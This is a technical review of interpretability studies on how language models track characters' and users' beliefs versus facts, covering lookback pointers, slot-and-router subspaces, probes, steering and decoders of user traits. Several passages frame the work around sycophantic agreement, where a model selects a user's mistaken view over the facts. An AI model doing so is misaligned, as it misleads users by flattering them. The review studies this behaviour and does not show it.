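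The experiment in the first row included a control. When the researchers changed the IDs at the names and containers but held the drink tokens fixed, the answer switched to "beer". When they let the drink tokens update too, the answer usually stayed the same. The account predicts this, because the pointer and the address then change together and still match. If the patch worked by disrupting the model, there would be no obvious reason for updating the drink tokens to restore the original answer.

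Prakash and colleagues also looked for a smaller part of each vector that was enough to produce these effects. They replaced only that part:

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o,

where h_o is the vector from the original run, h_c is the vector from the second run, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part that lies in the chosen subspace. For both tests at the last token, patching this subspace gave the same result as patching the whole vector. A search for a subspace that produces the predicted answer might find one that the model doesn't normally use, so the whole-vector results are the more important evidence.

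### When one character can see the other

If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model has to connect him to a drink he didn't pour. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. At later tokens, it uses a pointer to this ID to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about the character Bob was watching.

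To test this, Prakash and colleagues used one story in which the character asked about couldn't see the other's actions, so the answer was "unknown", and another in which the character could. Inserting vectors from the second run into the first at the visibility sentence changed "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Inserting them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they inserted vectors in both places. They conclude that the lookback happens in these middle layers, and that changing only one place leaves the pointer and the address mismatched.

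This is weaker evidence than the third answer. If the model copied the visibility information forward gradually over those layers, without a pointer, each patch alone would catch only part of the information, and patching both places would still work. The content of the payload is also uncertain. The researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences and found that the model needed information from those earlier sentences. They speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

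### Other models and tasks

The same patching tests gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models could also solve harder stories that had three characters, three objects and three drinks but no visibility sentences, and Qwen used the same two lookbacks on them. None of the models could reliably solve these harder stories when visibility sentences were included.

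Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the tests on BigToM, including the story about oat milk and almond milk. The correct answer in their version was almond milk, the second of the two. When they inserted a pointer from an unrelated story where the answer came first, Llama-3-70B-Instruct output "oat milk" instead. The insertion worked in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before. But the pointer occupied quite different subspaces in the two datasets, so a probe or steering vector built on one kind of story could fail on another, even if the model follows the same steps in both.

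Other teams have found similar lookups in tasks that don't involve beliefs. In Oh and Demberg (2026), *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, one box contains a rabbit and another a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. Oh and Demberg replaced only the attention patterns of certain heads with those from a prompt whose answer was in a different position. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score of "rabbit", which was not the answer to either prompt, by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt contained different objects in the same positions, the score of that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore determine which position the model reads from and carry very little of the content. The Llama models they tested also used such a circuit, but their tags showed up mainly in the key vectors, while Gemma's showed up in both the query and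 key vectors.

A model that looks things up when a question arrives may not need to keep a running record of the whole situation. Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using stories about putting objects into boxes and taking them out. They trained probes on the last token in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about reached almost 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), while probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts once the question specifies a box. If models handle characters' beliefs the same way, a probe applied before any question might detect little about what a character believes, even in a model that can answer correctly.

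Ordering IDs also become less reliable as the number of items grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which shares an author with the lookback study, tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 groups in the list, patching in a position near the beginning or end made the model choose the item there. This largely answers the worry about two-drink stories, because the model had many other wrong items to choose from. But in the middle of the list, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers in one small Gemma model, and many of the other answers were items close to the right position.

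Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use two other methods, finding the clause that contains the name in the question and following a pointer directly to the answer word. They built a formula that combines all three methods and compared its predictions with the Gemma model's probabilities, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. The order-based account of Prakash and colleagues may therefore hold for two or three characters but be incomplete for longer texts, including conversations in which people make many claims.

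Models also make errors about what one character believes another believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to five characters in the chain. Each additional character's view depends on a different event in the story. Without step-by-step reasoning, four leading models averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief but 20.0% with four characters in the chain. Enabling reasoning raised the four-character average to 60.5%. People found these questions hard too, although they had to answer without rereading the story.

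You et al. traced the errors in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event cut the probability of its answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Many wrong answers were correct for a shorter chain of beliefs. For example, when the question was where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, the model answered with where Amy thinks it is. In 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the paragraph that most affected the answer was the one supporting the shorter chain, which suggests that the models were retrieving evidence from the story for the wrong question.

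### Beliefs that nobody states

The CausalToM stories don't include beliefs that conflict with the facts, the feature that matters most for sycophancy. Nobody changes the contents of a container after filling it, so Bob either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. A model can answer by matching a character and a container to a drink, without representing that someone could be wrong. BigToM does include false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues describe their results on it as preliminary because they couldn't repeat every test. Their pseudocode also covers only questions for which the pointer finds a match, so it omits how the model gets from a failed match to "unknown", the step that most clearly requires it to represent that a character doesn't know something.

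The characters in these stories also never say what they believe, so the model has to infer it from what they did or saw. A user who writes "I believe the answer is (B)" states the belief outright. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that models store such beliefs directly, without the visibility lookup. Masking tests on dialogue examine how models retrieve beliefs in conversation. A lookup could explain how a model retrieves the user's "(B)" from the prompt, but not how it identifies helium as the correct answer.

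## How a stated belief is kept apart from reality

A short prompt reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues looked for where in the computation the model matches each sentence with the right colour. They mainly studied open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

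The model could store each colour with a label, such as "blue, according to Anna", or it could store the colours unlabelled and choose between them when the question arrives. Steele and colleagues argue for the unlabelled version. In their account, a value slot holds the colour, and a router at the position of the question selects the frame for the answer (Anna's view or reality). The slot and the router are small groups of directions in the residual stream, not separate parts of the network.

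Every prompt of this kind contains both colours, and the order of the two sentences varies at random, so a model that repeats the latest colour is right only half the time. Base models tended to do this, so the researchers put a few solved examples in front of the prompt, worded differently from the test items. The models then answered 82% to 100% of the belief questions correctly and gave the real colour in at most 3% of cases.

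### Searching for the part that matters

Patching a whole vector shows that something in it affects the answer, but not which part. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to look for that part.

The smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units each mix the inputs, as if the axes had been rotated by 20 degrees. For the inputs 0 and 1, the units have values of −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds these values and subtracts 1.8 to get −1.2, which counts as false because it is negative.

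We then run the network on 1 and 1, and copy only the first unit's value into the earlier run. If that unit represented the first input, the output should become true. But the copied value is 0.60, which leaves the total negative, at −0.26, so the output remains false. If we turn the axes back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and swapping that coordinate gives a total of 0.08, which counts as true. The network therefore represents its first input separately, along a direction that matches neither unit.

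Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so the method keeps the model fixed and learns the rotation as a matrix R, whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. As in the lookback experiments, the swap replaces only the part of a vector h that lies along these directions, RRᵀh, with the corresponding part from a second run, the donor. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the donor's answer as likely as possible after the swap, across many pairs of prompts.

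In the cup example, the prompt for the donor run might state that Anna believes the cup is red. If swapping eight directions out of thousands changes the answer from blue to red, those eight control the colour. Steele and colleagues test each learned subspace on prompts they did not use to find it, and compare it with a random subspace to see how much any swap of that size would change the answer.

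### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text can also imply a character's belief about the colour without stating it. In another set of prompts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control stated beliefs and another to control inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind. A score of 0 meant the subspace did no better than a random one, and a score of 1 meant it controlled the other kind of belief as well as the kind it was trained on.

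In the base models, the scores ran from 0.74 to 0.97, so stated and inferred beliefs largely share one representation, although only about three of the eight directions align. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B, the stated-belief subspace scored only 0.47 at controlling inferred beliefs, while the inferred-belief subspace scored 0.89 at controlling stated beliefs. Post-trained OLMo-2 didn't show this imbalance, so it may be specific to Qwen.

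The colour seems to enter the slot directly when a belief is stated, but to need a lookback to what the character observed when the belief is inferred. When the belief had to be inferred, swapping which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and about as often in the other two models tested. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in every case in Qwen and in 95% of cases in Mistral. Because the experiment edits the text, it shows that the inference depends on what the character saw but doesn't locate the attention heads that carry it out.

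Text can also state a character's belief and then give the character evidence against it. In 80 such stories about something being repainted, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini switched to the new colour 91% of the time if the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time if not. When the text repeated the stated belief after the repainting, the model always returned to it. These results cover only the model's behaviour, but they suggest that what a person says they believe can outweigh what they should have concluded.

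### Slot and router

The slot doesn't appear to mark whether a colour is believed or real. The prompt about Anna's cup contains both a believed colour and a real one. A subspace trained to control the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about reality, and the other way round, at 89% to 95% of full strength in Qwen and Mistral and slightly less in OLMo-2. The effect held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and a version with materials instead of colours gave a similar result.

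Some of this is unsurprising, because the slot is at the colour token, and "blue" is the same word whether it follows "Anna believes" or "In reality". Directions that only encode which colour word occurs there would transfer just as well. The slot result therefore matters less than the search for what distinguishes the two frames.

In the next test, the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the last token of the question and swapped in its contents from a donor prompt, in which someone holds a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. The model should answer green if the swap transferred a colour, but blue if it transferred only the instruction to answer from a belief. The answer changed from red to blue in all the test cases and was never green. A donor prompt about reality changed the answer from blue to red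 just as reliably.

As with the third answer in the lookback experiments, the model must have found "blue" in its own prompt.

| Model | Slot: effect on the other frame's answer | Router: effect on its own frame | Router: largest effect on the other frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the results of using the belief router to switch to reality, or the reality router to switch to belief. Further Qwen runs reached at most 0.28, still below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. Belief and reality therefore have separate routers, rather than one that works in both directions. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect one verb.

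One control inserted the belief signal into a question that already asked about a belief, which should have changed nothing. In Qwen it partly disrupted the answer, and in Mistral the test could not distinguish the router from a random subspace. Steele and colleagues attribute the Qwen failure to donor prompts that produce slightly unusual activations. That may be right, but it means the inserted signal does not act only as an instruction to answer from the belief.

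### How far to trust a learned subspace

A subspace found by training can control the model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) builds a small network where this happens. One hidden unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while another affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching a direction that combines the two lets variation in the first unit change the second, which changes the output, so the direction looks like the cause of the behaviour.

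More flexible searches are less reliable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map between them can be. In their experiments, they got perfect scores on a language task from networks with random weights. Steele and colleagues keep their map linear for this reason.

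The problem remains even when the method is linear. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with copying the whole vector. They examined 4,630 places in six base models where copying the whole vector had no reliable effect on the answer. A learned direction did have a reliable effect at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small. The cause was largely the training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger change in the output. They recommend reporting the whole-vector result next to every learned one. Steele and colleagues instead report a random baseline, which cannot rule out this kind of inflation.

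Their removal test is a better answer, because it inserts nothing. They ran the model normally and subtracted only the part of the vector that lies along the router:

h − RRᵀh.

In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut correct answers about the character's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. The answers shifted towards the colour from the other frame. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern from a lower baseline, with correct answers falling from 60% to 0% for belief and from 77% to 2% for reality. The models therefore rely on these routers in ordinary runs on these prompts, regardless of the exact size of the swap effects.

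The prompts are the narrowest part of the evidence, since they use only a handful of templates, short names and four colours. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy also varied with the sample of prompts. It passed the researchers' accuracy checks on only one of five samples, while the 14-billion-parameter model passed on all five.

### What a probe would have found

Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the colour tokens in the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B. In layers 1 to 28, it identified with 100% accuracy whether each colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence, and with shuffled labels its accuracy fell to about chance. The swaps show that the subspace controlling the colour doesn't depend on any such label, though a researcher with only the probe result would probably have concluded that the model labels each colour where it stores it. The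 probe's success may be weak evidence for that conclusion, because the words "believes" and "In reality" come just before the colours and attention can copy them forward.

This changes how the probe results on false-belief stories can be interpreted. Zhu and colleagues found that one probe could decode Noor's view and another the facts of the story, which suggests that the model stores two separate representations. The same result could occur if the model stores the contents once and selects from them differently for Noor's view and for the facts. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities because they were applied to the last token of a statement, where both the stored content and the selection could be present.

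A probe's position also affects what it can reveal. On the slot-and-router account, a probe on the user's sentence could recover what the user claimed, but would give little indication of whether the claim will determine the reply, because that depends on a selection the model makes at the question.

On this account, sycophantic agreement could arise in two ways. The model might lose the correct answer, so that no selection could recover it, or it might keep the correct answer but select the user's view when asked about the facts. In the second case, changing the router should bring the correct answer back. Steele and colleagues didn't test this with users. Their prompts also state the true colour, whereas when a user wrongly says "hydrogen", the model has to recall "helium" from its training.

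### Fiction, memory and hypotheticals

Belief is one of several ways a text can depart from the facts. For example, a flower can be red in reality, purple in a painting and blue in somebody's memory. Semanticists usually use different logics for belief, tense and possibility, while the linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated them as "mental spaces" that speakers set up and add information to in the same way. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked which view fits language models better. They studied three models of about 3 billion parameters and nine kinds of context, including dreams, films, hypotheticals and reported speech.

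They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to the others. Their score is

(rate on other contexts − random rate) / (rate on own context − random rate),

where each rate is the share of answers that change as intended. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The team had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, so two of the three models passed narrowly, and individual runs of both fell below the line. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than from any other kind of context.

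A weakness is that these tests count a switch to the donor's colour as a success, so a subspace that partly carried the colour itself would also score well. Steele and colleagues checked for this with paintings by giving the donor a different colour, and that colour transferred in at most 13% of cases. They do not report the same check for every pair of contexts.

Each new combination of contexts seems to get its own router in a common format, so "one router" is also a little misleading. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the model reused the slot for present beliefs, but the router for her past belief did not affect answers about her present belief, or vice versa. It is not yet known whether simple contexts such as paintings and dreams have separate routers.

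A model may have a representation even when a hand-built vector fails to steer the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along one such vector, the average difference between two contexts, changed 58% of answers, the same share as a random direction. Using one learned direction instead changed 88%, and using four learned directions changed all of them.

The last experiment in this series tested whether the belief a model reports is the one it acts on. The prompt gives an object a colour and adds a sorting rule: blue and green things go to Anna, red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen, one learned subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Another changed the recipient every time but the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases, and the study used only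 this one rule. Still, the Qwen result shows that changing what a model reports about a fact can leave its use of that fact unchanged, so an experiment that changes a model's report of the user's belief can't be assumed to change whether the model agrees with the user.

### The default to reality

When the prompt ends with "The cup is" and names no frame, models usually answer with the real colour. Steele and colleagues found that every model they tested did this, at rates from 75% to 100%. Models can also give the real colour when the question does name a frame. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 28%, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two colours at random, because it kept giving the true one.

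Three models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw, often repeating the latest colour instead, while three with 7 billion could. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, since after four solved examples Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% regardless of the order of events. Solved examples did not teach it to keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality. This is a problem for the work on other contexts, because most of it used models of this size.

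The size limit also depends on the task. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments. One of the system's studies uses almost the same prompts, but with facts the model must already know. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to say either where James thinks it is or where it really is. Pythia-1B, which has only a billion parameters, chose the correct answer from two options about 80% of the time on both types of question.

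Different attention heads mattered for the two questions. Switching off one head in an early layer cut Pythia-1B's accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% and had little effect on the factual question. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised its accuracy on the belief to 100%. This extends the separation to a fact learned in training, which the cup prompts don't cover. In larger models, the factual question depended on more heads, with 25 in Pythia-2.8B. Nobody has tested whether any of these heads pass information to the routers.

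Much stronger models show the default too. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered nearly every factual question correctly, but gave the character's false belief only 49% and 55% of the time, respectively.

The same thing happens when the belief is the user's own. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. When X was false, the models answered yes only 48% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%. The models could evidently report the belief, but they often judged whether X was true instead.

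This error is the opposite of sycophantic agreement, and how often it happens depends on how the belief is worded. After "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, while after "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher for false claims. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim during answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this increased the share of false beliefs reported correctly from 59% to 71% and barely affected the model's ability to judge the same claims. In the other nine models, the effect was small, mixed or absent.

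## Tracking the user's own belief across a conversation

Language models handle false beliefs much better when the belief belongs to someone other than the user. This finding comes from *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which introduced KaBLE, the 13,000-question benchmark that Nguyen and Salim used for their "Do I believe that X?" questions. Some KaBLE questions ask the model to confirm a belief the user has just stated, and others ask about a third person, as in "Mary believes that...". GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 93.4% and 22.0%.

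A later version of the study, published in a journal in 2025, covered 24 models. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released before GPT-4o were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 34.3% for GPT-4o and later models. When the belief was a third person's, the drop was 15.5% for the older models and only 1.6% for the newer ones. The newer models could evidently attribute false beliefs to a third person, so their trouble with users must have a cause other than a general inability to attribute false beliefs.

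James Zou, who co-wrote the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model asks for more context and explains that the figure is a myth. Zou considers this a gap in the model's understanding of its user. But the model may have registered the belief and judged the claim instead of answering the question, which is the confusion that Nguyen and Salim found.

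Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 reasoning traces from their ten models by strategy. In 42.9% of the traces, the model checked whether the claim was true. When the belief was false, those traces led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The user's stated confidence also seemed to affect accuracy. When the user claimed to be up to 80% confident, the five largest models correctly confirmed that the user held the false belief at least 73% of the time, but at "100% confident" their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points.

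Newer models did not do better. The table shows how often five of the ten models confirmed a false belief, first with the plain question and then with a reminder that the task was not fact-checking.

| Model | Plain question | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33% | 96% |

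Qwen 3.5, the most recent of the three families, had some of the lowest scores, but the reminder fixed most of its errors. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models and used only single-message prompts. Their results still show that a wrong answer to "Do I believe that X?" is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the user's belief. Researchers need to look at the activations to find out whether it does.

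### Probing simulated conversations

Harshil Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied how a model tracks a user's belief when the conversation drifts off topic. This single-author experiment used a compressed version of one model, Qwen3-8B, and was published on a personal website. It is useful mainly because its conversations are closer to ordinary chat.

Kamdar started with 121 claims that people often misjudge, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space or that honey goes bad. For each claim, GPT-5-mini played a user who believed it, a user who rejected it and a user who was unsure, with four conversations for each type of user and 1,452 in total. The simulated users were meant to reveal their belief without writing "I believe X". After the opening message, the conversation moved to an unrelated topic for three to six turns, then returned to the claim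 with a neutral question.

Kamdar trained two linear probes at each layer, one to predict the user's belief, with three possible labels, and the other to predict whether the claim was true. Kamdar trained both on 70% of the claims and tested them on the other 30%, so they could not succeed by memorising answers to particular claims.

The comparison was a word-only baseline that uses TF-IDF, a way of counting words that gives each word w in a text the weight

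n_w · log(N / N_w),

where n_w is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and N_w is the number of texts that contain the word. Common words like "the" count for little, while a telling word like "myth" counts for more.

| Where Kamdar read the probe | User's belief: probe | User's belief: word counts | Truth of the claim: probe | Truth of the claim: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
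| End of the opening message | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| End of the final question, after the detour | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |

Guessing would get the user's belief right 33% of the time. On the opening message, word counts predicted the belief almost as well as the probe did, so the simulated users' wording revealed their beliefs. After the detour, the probe beat word counts by 24 points, which Kamdar takes as a sign of a belief signal beyond vocabulary.

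That conclusion depends on what text the baseline was given, which Kamdar does not specify. If it was given the whole conversation, several turns about other topics diluted the clues in the opening message. The model avoids this problem because its attention heads can attend to the opening message alone. A fairer comparison is the word count on only the opening message, which scores 86.4%, higher than the probe's 81.7%. The probe shows that information about the opening message is available several turns later, but not whether that information is an attributed belief or just a trace of the user's phrasing.

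Better-matched prompts could separate the two. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes probes for a related property, what a user intends by a message. The study matches surface wording across prompts with different labels and tests each probe on a phrasing left out of its training. With prompts like these, recognising particular words does little to help a probe.

The accuracy figures for the truth of the claim are also less precise than they look, because the test set contains only about 36 claims and all twelve conversations about a claim share the same truth label. If the probe tends to classify all of a claim's conversations the same way, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

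### Blocking the opening message

Kamdar then tested how the user's belief reaches the final question by blocking attention, in every head and layer, from the last token to the part of the opening message that revealed the belief. The probe's accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, close to chance, while its accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80%. Kamdar trained new probes on the masked activations, so the drop doesn't simply mean that the old probes used the wrong direction.

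Information in the opening message can reach the last token in two ways. An attention head at the last token can copy it directly, or tokens in between can copy it first and pass it on. For example, the assistant's first reply might respond to the user's mistake, and later tokens could attend to that reply. Kamdar's mask blocked only the direct route. If the model had copied a record of the user's belief forward with each turn, the second route should have kept the probe accurate.

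The near-collapse therefore suggests that the model goes back to the user's original words to retrieve the belief, much as the lookback account describes for story characters. Kamdar points out that the model might still keep a persistent record that a linear probe can't easily read. The experiment also doesn't identify any tags or pointers, so it supports retrieval in general more than the specific lookback mechanism.

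Kamdar's result also doesn't show when the model retrieves the belief, because Kamdar read the probes only after the conversation had returned to the topic. If the model retrieves the belief on demand, a probe read halfway through the detour should do little better than guessing. This would be easy to check. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) applies linear probes to single turns and even single tokens in persuasive dialogues, which takes little compute once the activations are available.

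Kamdar also concludes that the model keeps separate representations of the user's belief and the facts. The masking result is weaker support for this than it seems, because the final question mentions the topic again and the model can recall from its training whether the Great Wall is visible from space. The user's opinion appears only in the conversation, so the mask cuts off the model's only source for it. The mask would have this uneven effect even if the model stored both kinds of information in the same directions once it had them. The result does suggest that cutting off the user's opinion leaves the model's information about the fact largely intact.

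### Why the steering failed

Kamdar tested whether the model uses the decoded belief by building a vector that pointed from "the user rejects the claim" to "the user believes it" and adding it at the last token in layer 21. Kamdar then looked for changes in the tone and length of the answer. Very large additions sometimes changed the answers, but not predictably.

Kamdar looked for the reason by computing a separate belief direction v for each fact and comparing pairs of them by their cosine similarity,

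cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average across facts was about 0.15. The direction that separates believers from doubters about honey is therefore mostly different from the one for the Great Wall.

This would make a general steering vector weak. If n directions of equal length have an average similarity of c, the typical similarity between one of them and their overall average is about

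√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n).

With 121 facts and c = 0.15, this comes to 0.40. Only about 16% of the squared length of an average vector would lie along the belief direction for any one fact, and the rest would push the activations in other directions.

Kamdar's suggestion that a model of this size has no easily accessible subspace for user belief goes further than the evidence. Each fact's direction rests on only four conversations with believers and four with doubters, so accidental differences between the conversations would lower the similarity between directions even if the model used a single shared one. The probe also reached 81.7% on claims it had never seen, so the model's representations of user belief must have something in common across facts. The shared part may be small, or the vector may have been a poor estimate of it. Steele and colleagues found with their own prompts that a simple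 difference vector could fail where a learned direction worked.

The outcome measure was also indirect. A model's representation of the user's belief could change without changing the length or tone of its answer. Asking the model "Do I think the Great Wall is visible from space?" would have tested the attribution more directly. Kamdar also tried activation patching, but it produced garbled text, possibly because of a bug. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the decoded belief affects the reply, which is what matters most for sycophantic agreement.

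### When the model is wrong about the user

Kamdar's labels record what GPT-5-mini was told to believe. If Qwen mistook a user for a believer, a probe that correctly reported Qwen's view would be marked wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) deals with this problem by taking its labels from the model's behaviour, though it studies traits such as gender, country and occupation instead of opinions about facts.

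Choi and colleagues start with questions whose answers depend on an assumption about the user. If a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model recommends a dress, it has probably assumed that the user is a woman. They call this assumption the model's "revealed belief". The same method could work for factual opinions. If a user asked for a short explanation of honey's shelf life, a researcher could check which misconception the model corrects.

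Researchers have to choose the questions carefully, because some create the assumption they are supposed to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to "write a story about me", the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had suggested about the user's gender. They found only two questions that worked well for gender in real conversations with the 8-billion-parameter model, and none for the 70-billion-parameter one.

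They fine-tuned a second copy of the language model as a decoder to read these assumptions from activations. The decoder receives activations from the first copy and a question in plain English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is, and writes an answer. In the training data, a hidden instruction described the user, but the decoder received activations only from the user's own message, so it couldn't simply read the description. The data covered 74 traits, and they held back six more for testing.

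On real conversations from a public dataset, the decoder for the smaller Llama model matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. Labels based on facts about the user can therefore give a less accurate picture of what the model assumes. For the same reason, Kamdar's 81.7% could understate how well the activations reflect what Qwen assumes about its users.

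Asking the model directly was less reliable on these conversations. The smaller model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. The larger one did so 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, while its decoder was correct 47% of the time. Gender is a sensitive subject, which may have made the larger model less likely to guess. Like the KaBLE results, these figures show that a model's answers about its user can differ from the information in its activations.

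Choi and colleagues also succeeded at the step where Kamdar failed. They adjusted the activations until the decoder output a different trait, then checked whether the original model's replies changed to match. This worked well when the decoder had access to all layers. A decoder with access to only a middle layer identified traits about as well, but changing its output had much less effect on the replies. Good decoding did not guarantee control with the probes on Noor's stories either.

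Choi and colleagues added a check that did not depend on the decoder's training. Tracing the model's computation had identified small groups of neurons linked to particular countries, including a group of 14 for France. When they strengthened the France neurons, the model treated the user as French more often, and the decoder's answers changed too. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) later generalised the approach by training assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Neither study reports an equivalent of the France experiment for stated beliefs about facts.

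### Separate subspaces for separate agents

Results can be much cleaner in artificial settings, where the researcher knows exactly what the model should represent. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences produced by two simple programs that respond to each other. Each program, or "agent", has a hidden state. It takes the other agent's last output as input, produces its own output and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities.

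As in the work on belief states, "belief" here means a probability distribution, in this case the one an ideal observer would hold over an agent's hidden state after seeing the exchange so far. When an agent receives input x and produces output y, the observer updates this distribution η by

η_new ∝ T^(y|x) η_old,

where the matrix T^(y|x) contains the probability of producing y and moving from each state to each other state, given x. The beliefs are therefore the observer's beliefs about the agents, and nothing in the setup represents what one agent thinks is true.

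Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the observer can keep a separate distribution for each agent without losing any information if the agents' states were unrelated at the start. Keeping them separate also takes fewer numbers. If the first agent has three hidden states, and the second has three hidden states and three possible outputs, a joint description needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, while separate ones need only 3 + 3 × 3 − 2 = 10. In a larger setup with five agents passing messages, the totals are 59,048 and 40.

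The trained networks used the compact representation. Linear probes on the last layer recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. In the message-passing setup with three to five agents, the number of dimensions the network used closely matched the prediction for separate beliefs.

The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, leaving the rest of the vector as it was. They measured success as

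(D_none − D_patch) / (D_none − D_floor),

where D is the distance between the network's predictions and the correct ones. D_none is the distance if the patch does nothing, D_patch is the distance after patching, and D_floor is the network's usual error. The patch closed about 98% of the gap. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned how its predictions should depend on the belief. Some of the other processes they tried were not steerable in this way.

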